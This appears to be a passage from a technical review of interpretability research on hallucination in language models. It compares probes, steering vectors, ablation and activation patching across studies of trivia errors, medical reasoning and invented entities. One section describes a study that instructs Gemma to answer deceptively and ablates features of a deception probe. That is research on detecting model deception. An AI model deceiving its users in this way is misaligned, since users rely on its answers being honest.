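Roy and colleagues found no benefit from steering. For each of seven models, they took TriviaQA questions that the model had answered wrongly, added a vector during generation and counted how many answers became correct. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and the correction rate was 0% in all 42 combinations of model and strength. It was still 0% when they added the vector at the final layer instead, and when the model sampled its answers rather than always choosing the most likely token.

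Roy and colleagues steered with the difference between the mean hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers, computed after reducing the states to their main components and then mapped back. They call this direction "probe-derived", although it is not the probe's weight vector. They added it at one layer and one position, the last token of the prompt. Whichever sign pointed towards hallucination, three of the six doses had that sign, so at most 21 of the 42 settings had a reasonable chance of helping.

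The outcome measure was also strict, because only an exact match with a reference answer counted as a correction. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector cannot supply a specific answer, such as the name of a river or film director. It can correct an answer only if the model has already stored the right one and scores a wrong one slightly higher. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M got about nine in ten of these questions wrong, and they probably lacked most of the facts.

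A fairer test would measure whether the model became less confident in its wrong answers or declined to give them. "I don't know" is a much better reply than a false name, but it counted as a failure in this experiment. Six of the seven models had little reason to decline because they had no instruction training, but Qwen2.5-7B could have declined, as chat models sometimes do when asked to describe a person who does not exist. A more sensitive measure is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the model's own wrong answer, which works even for the base models.

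Even so, a rate of exactly zero is strange. The seven models gave about 2,430 wrong answers, and each was steered at six doses. Any push strong enough to change many answers should make a few of them correct by luck. With sampling, this should happen even without a push. In Armstrong and colleagues' TriviaQA test, at least a sixth of the questions that the model's default answer got wrong had a correct answer among five samples.

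One possible explanation for the 0% correction rate is that adding the vector never changed the output. If the model always picks the most likely token and the vector doesn't change which token that is, every wrong answer stays unchanged. The same could happen with sampling if the steered and unsteered runs used the same random seed, and the experiments did use fixed seeds, according to the paper. The rate would also be 0% if steering turned every answer into nonsense, but that seems unlikely at one standard deviation.

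Roy and colleagues report nothing that would settle this. They do not say how many answers changed, show any steered answers, or give results for random vectors or for the model's fluency. They describe a software problem that can make code for saving hidden states fail silently, and say they designed their extraction code to avoid it. A check on the steering code, such as confirming that it changed the next-token probabilities, would have made the null result much more informative.

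If the push worked as described, zero corrections among Qwen2.5-7B's roughly 180 wrong answers would put the true correction rate at any one dose below about 2%. A constant vector at one position would be a very poor way to get exact answers to trivia questions. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that pushes at several layers or positions might do better, and they limit their description of the detected signal as "not a causal control point" to one class of intervention. Even that limited claim needs evidence that the intervention took effect.

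### Why the results differ

The studies agree more than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Vector | Outcome | Dose and place | Controls | Side effects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mean difference; probe weights for comparison | True and informative answers | 15 to 20 standard deviations, 48 heads, every token | Random directions | Disturbance on web text, informativeness |
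| Marks and Tegmark | Mean difference and probe weights | TRUE or FALSE verdict on a supplied statement | Gap between class means by the probe's reading, end of statement | Direction for likely text | None |
| *A Single Direction of Truth* | Probe weights | Unsupported content in summaries | Up to 60 units, one layer, once | Unsteered model only | Repetition |
| Lee and colleagues | Mean difference; probe weights for comparison | Choice among supplied answers | Up to 2 units, one layer | Ten random vectors | None |
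| Roy and colleagues | Mean difference | Exactly correct answer | Up to 3 standard deviations, one layer, once | None | None |

Four of the five studies steered with the logistic-regression weights, but only *A Single Direction of Truth* relied on them for its main result. The other three used the weights for comparison and generally found that they worked less well than the mean difference. Roy and colleagues did not steer with their probe's weights, so their negative result does not directly test the direction the probe had learned.

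The outcome each study measured explains why some succeeded and others failed better than the choice of vector does. Roy and colleagues used the type of vector that usually steers better, so that choice does not account for the difference. A model can change a verdict by switching between two words, rank a correct option first by preferring text it was given, and avoid unsupported claims in a summary by adding less. Of the outcomes measured, only an exactly correct trivia answer requires the model to produce a missing fact.

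Two of the studies used TriviaQA. Steering removed a net of about 14% of LLaMA-7B's errors when Li and colleagues had it choose between a correct and a false answer, but it removed none when Roy and colleagues required their models to write the answer. Choosing is clearly the easier task, but the difference in task can't explain the whole gap because the studies also used different models and steering vectors.

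The interventions also differed in strength. Li and colleagues pushed 48 heads by at least 15 standard deviations at every token, while Roy and colleagues pushed one layer by at most three at a single token. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the standard deviations refer to different vectors, but the second intervention made it much easier for the model's output to continue as before. A single push can be enough to change the output, as the summaries show, though that push was strong enough to come with severe repetition.

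No study in the table tests steering on ordinary factual errors in answers the model wrote itself while also using random controls of matched strength and fully reporting side effects. The closest is the medical-question test by Vankadaru and colleagues, in which targeted steering did not reliably outperform random controls.

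## Removing the direction and swapping hidden states

Steering only tests whether a direction is sufficient to change a model's answer, and a large enough push can do that even along a direction the model does not normally use. To find out whether the model relies on a direction, researchers have to remove information from the hidden state or swap it for information from another run. They use directional ablation or concept erasure to remove it, and activation patching to swap it. Concept erasure tries to remove everything a linear probe could use.

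### Erasing from saved states and erasing inside the model

Removing a direction from saved hidden states and refitting a probe cannot show that the model depends on the direction. Researchers have to remove it while the model runs and check the output.

Refitting on saved states can be uninformative even about the probe. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) does not report such results because the equal-means theorem largely determines them in advance. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) removed three mean-difference directions from saved states, and a three-way classifier's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below chance (33.3%). When Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so the earlier drop came from using the same examples to compute the directions and to test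 the classifier.

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned removal inside the running model into a general method called amnesic probing. They fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. They then delete all these directions inside the running model and measure how much its behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main finding: how well a probe predicts a property need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

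Repeatedly refitting the probe and removing its direction matters because a probe uses only one of many possible readouts. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden state stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read the label from the second copy, and so can the model. If the model used the second copy all along, its behaviour does not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never needed the label.

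Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 training runs. On two of the three tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when that direction was removed. When up to 100 of the 128 directions were removed, they lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% for random sets of the same size.

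A hundred probe directions also contain much besides the label, so some of that loss may come from deleting other information, an effect that removing random directions doesn't match. For a two-way label such as hallucinated or correct, deleting only the direction of the difference between the class means removes less. In Jiang's example, that direction is (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies.

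Even this erasure removes only linear information at one layer and one token. In one of Jiang's runs, a network still solved its task after the erasure had reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining information may have been nonlinear, or the network may have recovered it from other positions. Language models have many more positions and layers from which to recover it.

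### A probe's subspace and a searched one

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) compares the two kinds of direction at the same layer, using date arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers asked the model questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A linear probe on the hidden state after an early layer predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then used a version of distributed alignment search, with gradient descent, to look for four directions whose removal would affect the model's answers.

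| What they removed | Accuracy on date questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| The probe's subspace | 0.6 points lower |
| Random four-dimensional subspaces (average of 25) | 0.04 points lower |
| The searched four-dimensional subspace | 0% |

The average angle between the probe's subspace and the searched one was 88 degrees, as expected for two random subspaces of that size. In three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, removing a searched subspace also caused a drop of 44 to 51 points.

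The collapse is less surprising than it looks, because the paper's supplement says the search maximised the damage that ablation does. The damage was fairly specific. Accuracy on 160 arithmetic and counting prompts did not change, though accuracy on 80 questions about removing some items from a group fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The supplement also reports that after the ablation, none of the model's answers to the date questions began with a whole number. The model may therefore need the four directions for recognising that such a question calls for a number, and not for the calculation itself.

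The other half of the result is better supported. Deleting the probe's subspace made almost no difference, even though the date was almost perfectly readable. Deleting four-dimensional subspaces found by repeated probing or by LEACE did not lower accuracy either. Redundancy could explain this, because the dates remain in the prompt and later layers can retrieve them again after such an early intervention. The experiment shows that the model does not need the probe's directions at that point, but it does not show that the model makes no use of the date.

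A probe direction need not be this far from the one a causal search finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear regressions to Llama-2-7B's hidden states to predict people's birth years. If the hidden states are described by their principal components, which are uncorrelated, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

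where λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. The resulting direction was 85 degrees from the searched one, and changing the state along it did nothing to the model's predictions. With a strong penalty the angle fell to 26 degrees, and the intervention worked nearly as well as one along the searched direction.

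Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its effect on the model, so the probe did not find this direction from the labels alone. They studied regression on a continuous quantity and left logistic probes to future work. Tiwari and colleagues found a related problem with logistic regression on true and false statements. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty, but the features it weighted most changed almost completely. Of the top 30 features without a penalty, only about four were still in the top 30 at C = 0.01. When an ablation finds no effect, the result may therefore be due more to the choice of penalty than to how the model works.

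Removing a probe's subspace does sometimes lower accuracy more than removing a random one. *H-Probes* (2026) ablated the subspace of a probe for the structure of a model's reasoning steps. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on maths problems by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 points for a random subspace of equal size.

### A deception probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe direction that affects behaviour and asked which parts of it cause the effect. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Its direction comes from a regression with no penalty to tune, which also accounts for whether a statement is negated.

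They split the hidden state using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways: by how well each aligns with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed sets of features while the model was running and counted how often its answer flipped.

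| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6% to 7% |
| 16 features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | under 1% |

Each figure is an average over five runs of 600 statements. The direction is at least partly causal, but the features most similar to it account for only a small share of the effect. Removing those features took away more than twice as much of the hidden state as removing the shared ones (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), so the size of the change does not explain their small share. The alignment ranking leaves out how strongly each feature is active. If a feature points along the probe but is rarely active, there is usually nothing to remove.

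The random control, a set of 16 random features, is a fair comparison for the other sets of 16 but not for the whole direction. That would need random directions that account for as much of the hidden state as the whole direction does.

The flips do not make the model honest. In a separate count with the shared features, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False", only four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Most flips went toward "False" partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Deleting a feature also always pushes the state the same way, because its activation is never negative, so this kind of ablation is partly steering. Replacing each activation with its average would remove the information without the constant push.

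### Medical errors: erasure hurts and steering does not help

Liu studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model wrote out its reasoning ten times for each question. When at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could evidently answer the question. These are reasoning errors, and not all of them are hallucinations in the narrower sense, but the design resembles a hallucination probe on a model's own answers.

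The main probe used the hidden state at the end of the answer to separate overthinking from other kinds of error. The abstract reports a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but the results section gives that as the plain accuracy and 62.3% as the balanced accuracy. The probe caught 34% of overthinking errors and correctly passed 90% of the others, which averages 62% and so supports the lower figure. Always choosing the larger class would have given a plain accuracy of 66.7%, so the signal is real but weak. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers did better, with an accuracy of 81.5%.

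Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, the strength, and the number of layers and directions. None reliably raised accuracy. The main targeted vector changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). About 10.5% of all the answers in Liu's annotated data were overthinking errors, so perfect steering could not have gained much more than ten points, and the interval rules out correcting more than about a quarter of these errors. This null result is much more informative than Roy and colleagues' zero corrections on trivia, because Liu checked that the intervention changed the model's behavior. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and a refusal vector added with the same code had its intended effect.

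Pushing hidden states from incorrect towards correct along the direction that all the error types share lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered it by 3.6 points, with 177 correct answers lost and 131 wrong ones fixed (p = 0.01). Ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

The evidence from erasure is moderate. The drop puts the result about 2.2 standard deviations below the average for random directions, but ten random directions are too few to establish how rare such a drop is. A version that adjusted for the spread within each class produced a drop of 2.1 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12). The abstract calls the method LEACE, but Liu explains in a footnote that it is a plain mean-difference projection and that the full LEACE method was not tested. This matters because the plain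 projection removes the component's average along with its variation, so part of the drop could come from the resulting constant shift.

If the drop is real, it is evidence against the direction causing errors, because removing such a direction should have raised accuracy. Liu suggests that the direction may overlap with others that the model needs for medical reasoning, so that any change to it causes damage, or that it may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning. Liu accepts that the data fit both explanations equally well.

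Removing a direction can hurt performance even when steering along it does nothing. Suppose the component along a direction is +1 for some questions and −1 for others, and the later layers use its sign to choose an answer. Adding 0.5 to this component leaves the signs unchanged, but removing it sets every value to 0, and the model loses the information. Adding 2 turns the negative values positive, which corrects an answer only if its sign was wrong. Adding a constant can therefore fix many errors only if most of them need the same change.

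Liu also found that the probe's confidence on individual questions did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). A small neural network that computed a different change for each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. A correction that depends on the question may work where a fixed one fails, but the evidence is one modest gain among many attempts.

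### Swapping states between a correct and a hallucinated run

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) tested removing a direction and patching hidden states in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a preliminary experiment, a direction extracted from the hidden states distinguished hallucinated from correct runs with about 80% accuracy. Removing that direction during generation did not prevent hallucination, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. The paper gives no sample size, rates or random control for this experiment.

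The signal may have reappeared because later layers rebuilt it from copies in other directions or at other tokens. It may also have returned through the text, since every token after a false name can attend to that name. In that case, the direction would record an error the model has already made, and we should not expect removing it to prevent the error.

For the patching experiment, Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, the model sometimes correctly wrote Naypyidaw but more often wrote Yangon. Because the experiment compares runs of the same prompt, differences in topic or wording cannot explain the result. The main test used eight of these prompts with three trials each. Akarlar replaced the hidden state at the first generated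 token with the state from a run with the opposite outcome, one layer at a time.

| State inserted | Outcome counted | Rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a hallucinated run into a correct one (layer 20) | Hallucinated | 87.5% | 24 |
| From a correct run into a hallucinated one (layer 24) | Correct | 33.3% | 24 |
| From a correct run of a different prompt into a hallucinated one | Correct | 12.5% | 48 |
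| From another hallucinated run into a hallucinated one | Correct | 12.5% | 24 |
| None, with the prompt sampled afresh | Correct | 10.4% | 48 |

The first two rows each show the best of 28 layers. Averaged over all layers, a swap spoiled a correct answer 68.5% of the time and repaired a wrong one 16.0% of the time.

The repair effect is uncertain. The difference between 33.3% and 10.4% has a p-value of 0.025, but Akarlar did not correct for testing 28 layers and describes the results for the best layers as exploratory. The correction rate for a single swap at layer 20 also varied across the paper's three sweeps, from 12.5% to 20.8% to 29.2%. Akarlar reports that repair needs a sustained intervention, because the rate rose from 12.5% with one patched token to 33.3% with four. But that is a rise from three to eight of 24 trials, which could easily be chance.

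The spoiling effect lacks its most important control, a measure of how often a correct run turns into a hallucination without a patch or with a patch from another correct run. Even without a patch, about 55% of samples from the 27 prompts were hallucinated and 32% were correct, according to the counts in the paper's appendix. On the eight patched prompts, a fresh sample was correct only about one time in ten. If any disturbance returned the model to its usual distribution of answers, correct runs would often become hallucinated and hallucinated runs would seldom become correct.

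Akarlar explains the asymmetry differently, by treating hallucination as an attractor, a region of hidden-state space that is easy to enter and hard to leave. On this account, removing one direction fails because the later layers pull the state back into the region. Akarlar bases this interpretation on the patching rates, and did not measure the boundaries of any such region or track a disturbed state back into it. The model's ordinary tendency to give the wrong answer would produce the same asymmetry.

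Akarlar also argues that the prompt determines the region before generation begins. A probe on the end-of-prompt state predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. But within each of the three largest prompt categories, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant. The probe mostly detected the type of prompt, such as arithmetic or a question about an invented treaty.

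### Swapping one component instead of the whole state

Akarlar's swaps replaced the entire hidden state at one token. By then the two runs had usually produced different words, so the inserted state contained the identity of a word and a prediction of the next one, along with anything that might mark the answer as false. A successful swap therefore shows that something in the state matters, but not whether it is the probe direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own swap, which replaced every component at once and so could not show how many dimensions carried the effect.

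To test one direction, researchers can exchange only the component along it:

h′ = h + (u·h(other run) − u·h)u.

Emneby and colleagues used this swap in their birth-year experiment. For example, they took the component from the run for a person born in the 1980s and inserted it into the run for someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The inserted value comes from the other run, so the experimenters don't have to choose how large a change to make.

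Even so, the new state may never occur naturally, and this can create a false effect. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 in correct runs and −1 in hallucinated ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. Neither coordinate explains the model's hallucinations.

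Now swap the component along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2, from a correct run at (1, 0) into a hallucinated run at (−1, 0). The components are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap adds √2·u = (1, 1) and gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The diagonal seems to control the answer only because the swap activated a pathway that the model never uses. The inserted component had a natural value, but the combination of coordinates is new. Emneby and colleagues say that copying natural values limits this risk. It does prevent an excessive push, but the example shows that it cannot remove the risk. Swapping each coordinate separately would expose the problem, because neither swap changes the output.

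A causal search is especially prone to this kind of false effect because it tries many directions to find one that changes the output. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used separate prompts to find and test a direction, and compared the result with a random direction. It also ran the whole search on a model with random weights. The search never succeeded there, so it cannot produce the effect without something the model has learned. These controls do not show whether a trained model uses the pathway in its normal operation.

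The corresponding experiment for hallucination would take correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt and swap only the component of their hidden states along the probe direction or the mean difference. Patching correct runs with states from other correct runs would provide the missing baseline. Akarlar's paired runs would suit this test well, but with 24 trials per condition, it could detect only a large effect.

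## Invented entities: detecting a fake name and refusing to answer

A language model asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, can invent a city or decline to answer. Steering should be easier here than on ordinary factual questions, because the right response is much the same for every fake name and the model needs no extra knowledge to give it. On ordinary questions, adding a constant vector to the hidden state cannot supply the missing fact.

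### A perfect probe and a model that fabricates

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional hidden states. They wrote 50 questions about invented places, molecules, treaties and people, and 50 matched questions about real ones. They scored each question with a logistic-regression probe trained on the end-of-prompt states of the other 99. From layer 5 onwards, the probes separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. Yet in the steering tests, the unmodified model made up answers to about 70% of questions about fake entities.

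The probe here is trained to predict whether an entity exists, so a perfect score doesn't mean it can predict which fake names the model will refuse to discuss and which it will write about as if they were real.

### Directions made from opening words

To compare detection with control, Galeone and colleagues needed a direction for each. They built both from the model's output matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's row, so adding the row to the state raises the token's score. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows of words that typically open one type of reply and subtracted the average for the opposite type:

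detection = mean(I, Unfortunately, There, It, This) − mean(The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1)

refusal = mean(No, cannot, doesn't, I) − mean(The, Yes, is, It)

The cosine between the first detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detection direction, the difference between the mean hidden states for questions about fake and real entities, involves no choice of words. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Both detection directions separated fake from real entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

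The value of 0.12 says very little about the model, because the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. Suppose the rows of different tokens are equally long and otherwise unrelated. Each shared word then adds or subtracts 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 in the product of the two directions. Two additions and one subtraction leave 0.05, and dividing by the directions' lengths gives

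cosine = 0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

We would therefore expect a cosine of about 0.11 even if uncertainty and refusal were unrelated. Galeone and colleagues found values of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families, and treat this consistency as a sign of something general about language models. Much of the consistency probably comes from using the same word lists each time. The cosine was also almost identical before and after Gemma's chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200), which mainly shows that this training hardly changed the relevant rows of the output matrix.

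The cosine of −0.06 is more informative because the mean difference comes from hidden states. It shows that the mean difference is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a slight tilt away from it. For comparison, two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. When Galeone and colleagues added the mean difference during generation, the model refused less often and fabricated more. They give no rates for this test, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. But a vector that reliably lowers refusals does influence the behaviour, with the opposite sign to what they expected.

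### The detection direction does steer

Adding 15 units of the hand-picked detection direction at layers 20 to 25 reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about fake entities, and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real ones. This direction worked reasonably well, although the paper's title suggests that detection directions fail to control the model.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to improve on this by rotating the detection direction towards the refusal direction:

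d(θ) = cos θ × detection + sin θ × (part of refusal at right angles to detection).

At 15 degrees, the new vector still has a cosine of 0.97 with the detection direction, while its cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37. They tested this vector, again with 15 units, on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
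| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible-sounding invented facts | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The vector produced 10 more refusals in the first group and 14 more in the second, but also one false positive among 55 real questions. The effect is useful, although with so few real questions, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 10%.

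It is much less clear that the rotation helped. The reported results for the 115-question test don't include the unrotated detection direction. The only direct comparison used 20 fake entities. The model refused to answer about 12 of them without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 after a 15-degree rotation. Steering with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction produced 16 refusals. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is too small to distinguish the angles. They also report random-vector results for output format but not for these refusal tests.

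### Why the angle does not predict control

Galeone and colleagues used output format as their example of a behaviour that the same direction can both detect and control. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always wrapped it in the markers that display text as code. They subtracted the output row for the code marker from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated prompts that led to wrapped output from prompts that led to clean output. Adding 3.5 units of it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping from every answer, while 100 random directions and ten unrelated token pairs had no effect.

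The alignment is perfect in this case because the same vector is used for detection and control. When Galeone and colleagues built a separate detection direction from hidden states, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls format, as it was for hallucination. They therefore conclude that the cosine between the two directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. This finding deserves more attention than the 83-degree angle, and it agrees with the earlier algebra, which showed that a direction's AUC does not determine its causal effect.

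Another proposed criterion is whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction had an AUC of about 1 and the refusal direction only about 0.7, but the two AUCs were measured against different kinds of label. The format label matches what the model is about to write, which a direction made from the competing first tokens should predict well. The hallucination label is whether the entity exists, and the model often responds differently to two fake names, although both have the same label. Testing whether the refusal direction predicts refusals would be a fairer comparison.

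*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's end-of-prompt state to separate upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.944. The questions were about real facts, and the model refused only questions about events after its training cutoff. Multiplying the probe direction by the output matrix gave the highest scores to ten versions of the token "as", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff".

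The paper then steered with three vectors: the probe's weights, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and a vector optimised to produce refusal openings. Each made most wrong answers begin like refusals, even though the vectors were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Two directions that control the same behaviour can thus be almost as far apart as Galeone and colleagues' detection and refusal directions, so a large angle is not evidence that two directions belong to separate mechanisms.

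Controlling the opening also only partly controlled the answer. Adding the probe direction at 0.9 times the hidden state's length made 97% of 30 wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals. The others continued into an answer, sometimes after words like "As of 2024". Forcing the model to start with the refusal opening, without changing any hidden state, produced about the same share of completed refusals. The vector therefore seems to work mostly by determining the first word. The same could be true of Galeone and colleagues' vectors, which they built from opening words and added near the end of the network.

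### Fake names and rare tokens

An invented name such as "Karvistan" is also an unusual string of letters. A probe could separate it from "France" because its tokens are rare or seldom occur together, without detecting whether the model has learned facts about the place. This is a serious concern because one of Galeone and colleagues' own detectors classified 83% of the entities correctly using only the length of the name's input embedding, which is fixed before the first layer runs.

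They reply that the model also separates common real entities from obscure ones, which one attention head did with an AUC of 0.993. But obscure real names such as "Nauru" tend to have rare tokens too, so this result doesn't rule out token rarity as the explanation.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to "Wilson Brown" as a basketball player and to "20 Angry Men" as a film title. Both names combine ordinary words in unfamiliar ways, so rare tokens cannot explain the response. The feature could still be detecting that a phrase is unfamiliar, but that is closer to what a fake-name detector should do than detecting rare tokens.

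*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) compares real and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, airports, proteins and medical conditions. In LLaMA3-8B, a classifier trained on celebrities was 91.5% to 99% accurate on the other seven categories. Classifiers trained on questions that need no facts about the entity, such as the last letter of "Marie Curie", were close to chance on the original questions. We might expect a classifier that only detected odd spelling to transfer in both cases. However, the method first compresses the hidden states without using the labels, so it may have lost information about whether the entity was familiar in the questions that need no facts.

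A better test would include both rare-looking names that the model has learned about and made-up names composed of common words. It would then check whether the probe tracks how rare a name looks or the model's knowledge of it.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues started from real players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if Gemma got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched a sparse autoencoder for features that were active at the last token of one kind of name but not the other. They scored each feature by the entity type on which it worked worst, and kept the top feature for known entities and the top one for unknown entities.

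The features were found in the base model but tested in the chat version. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities, and could make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about the nonexistent Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream also greatly reduced refusals. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered the attention that later heads paid to the name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it. This is a plausible explanation of how detecting an unfamiliar name leads the model not to answer.

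The doses were large, around twice the length of the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities and confirmed the effect: refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the name's last token. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), and raising it to the value reached in the original steering added 12 points. The original result therefore depended on changing several tokens and on values that the feature never takes on ordinary questions.

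Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped only the hidden states' component along one direction, a test still missing for ordinary hallucinations. The table gives the effect as a share of the normal difference in refusal rates, which was 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama.

| Direction | Model | Unknown-entity value put into a known-entity question | Known-entity value put into an unknown-entity question |
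|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Mean difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Mean difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither sparse feature had any effect clearly different from zero. But in Llama, setting one component to naturally occurring values at one token of a question about a known entity raised refusals by about 40 points. This is strong evidence that a mean-difference direction can be sufficient for a behaviour. It does not prove that the model ordinarily refuses for this reason, because the combination of components may still be unnatural.

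The reverse swap in Llama barely reduced refusals, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information. Similarly, when Che and Li removed a direction for refusing instructions, refusals fell by 5 points if they removed it in only one place and by 45 if they removed it at every layer and token. Such redundancy may also explain why Ferrando and colleagues got a much larger effect from removing the direction from the weights than from the swap at one token.

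### A replication in a larger model

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* compares sparse features like Ferrando and colleagues' with ordinary probes in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best sparse feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). Logistic regression reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and the mean difference reached 0.859. Vicentino treats the feature and the logistic-regression probe as statistically indistinguishable, and argues that the feature's advantage is that it is easier to interpret. But the intervals are wide enough that the probe could be considerably better.

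Vicentino then asked whether the feature could improve calibration, meaning that the model answers when it has learned the facts and otherwise refuses. Steering with the single feature had no effect on calibration. Removing 200 features made the answers to questions about known entities worse. Another model, Claude, checked them and found that wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Before this check, the removal had looked like a success, with an effect between four and eight standard deviations from that of removing random sets.

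The intervention changed the model's behaviour more than matched random changes did, but it made the answers worse. Before the intervention, the model was correct on only 8% of supposedly known entities, which left little room to detect harm to good answers and makes this a poor setting for testing calibration.

### How a detector can affect refusal from a right angle

Some information about familiarity must reach the output in any model that refuses selectively. Llama 3.2 1B refused all of Galeone and colleagues' fake entities while answering questions about real ones, even though its hand-picked detection and refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.20. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that detection and action are independent. A simpler possibility is that a later layer reads one direction and writes along another. If u marks an unfamiliar name and r promotes refusal, the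 layer could compute

h′ = h + k(u·h)r,

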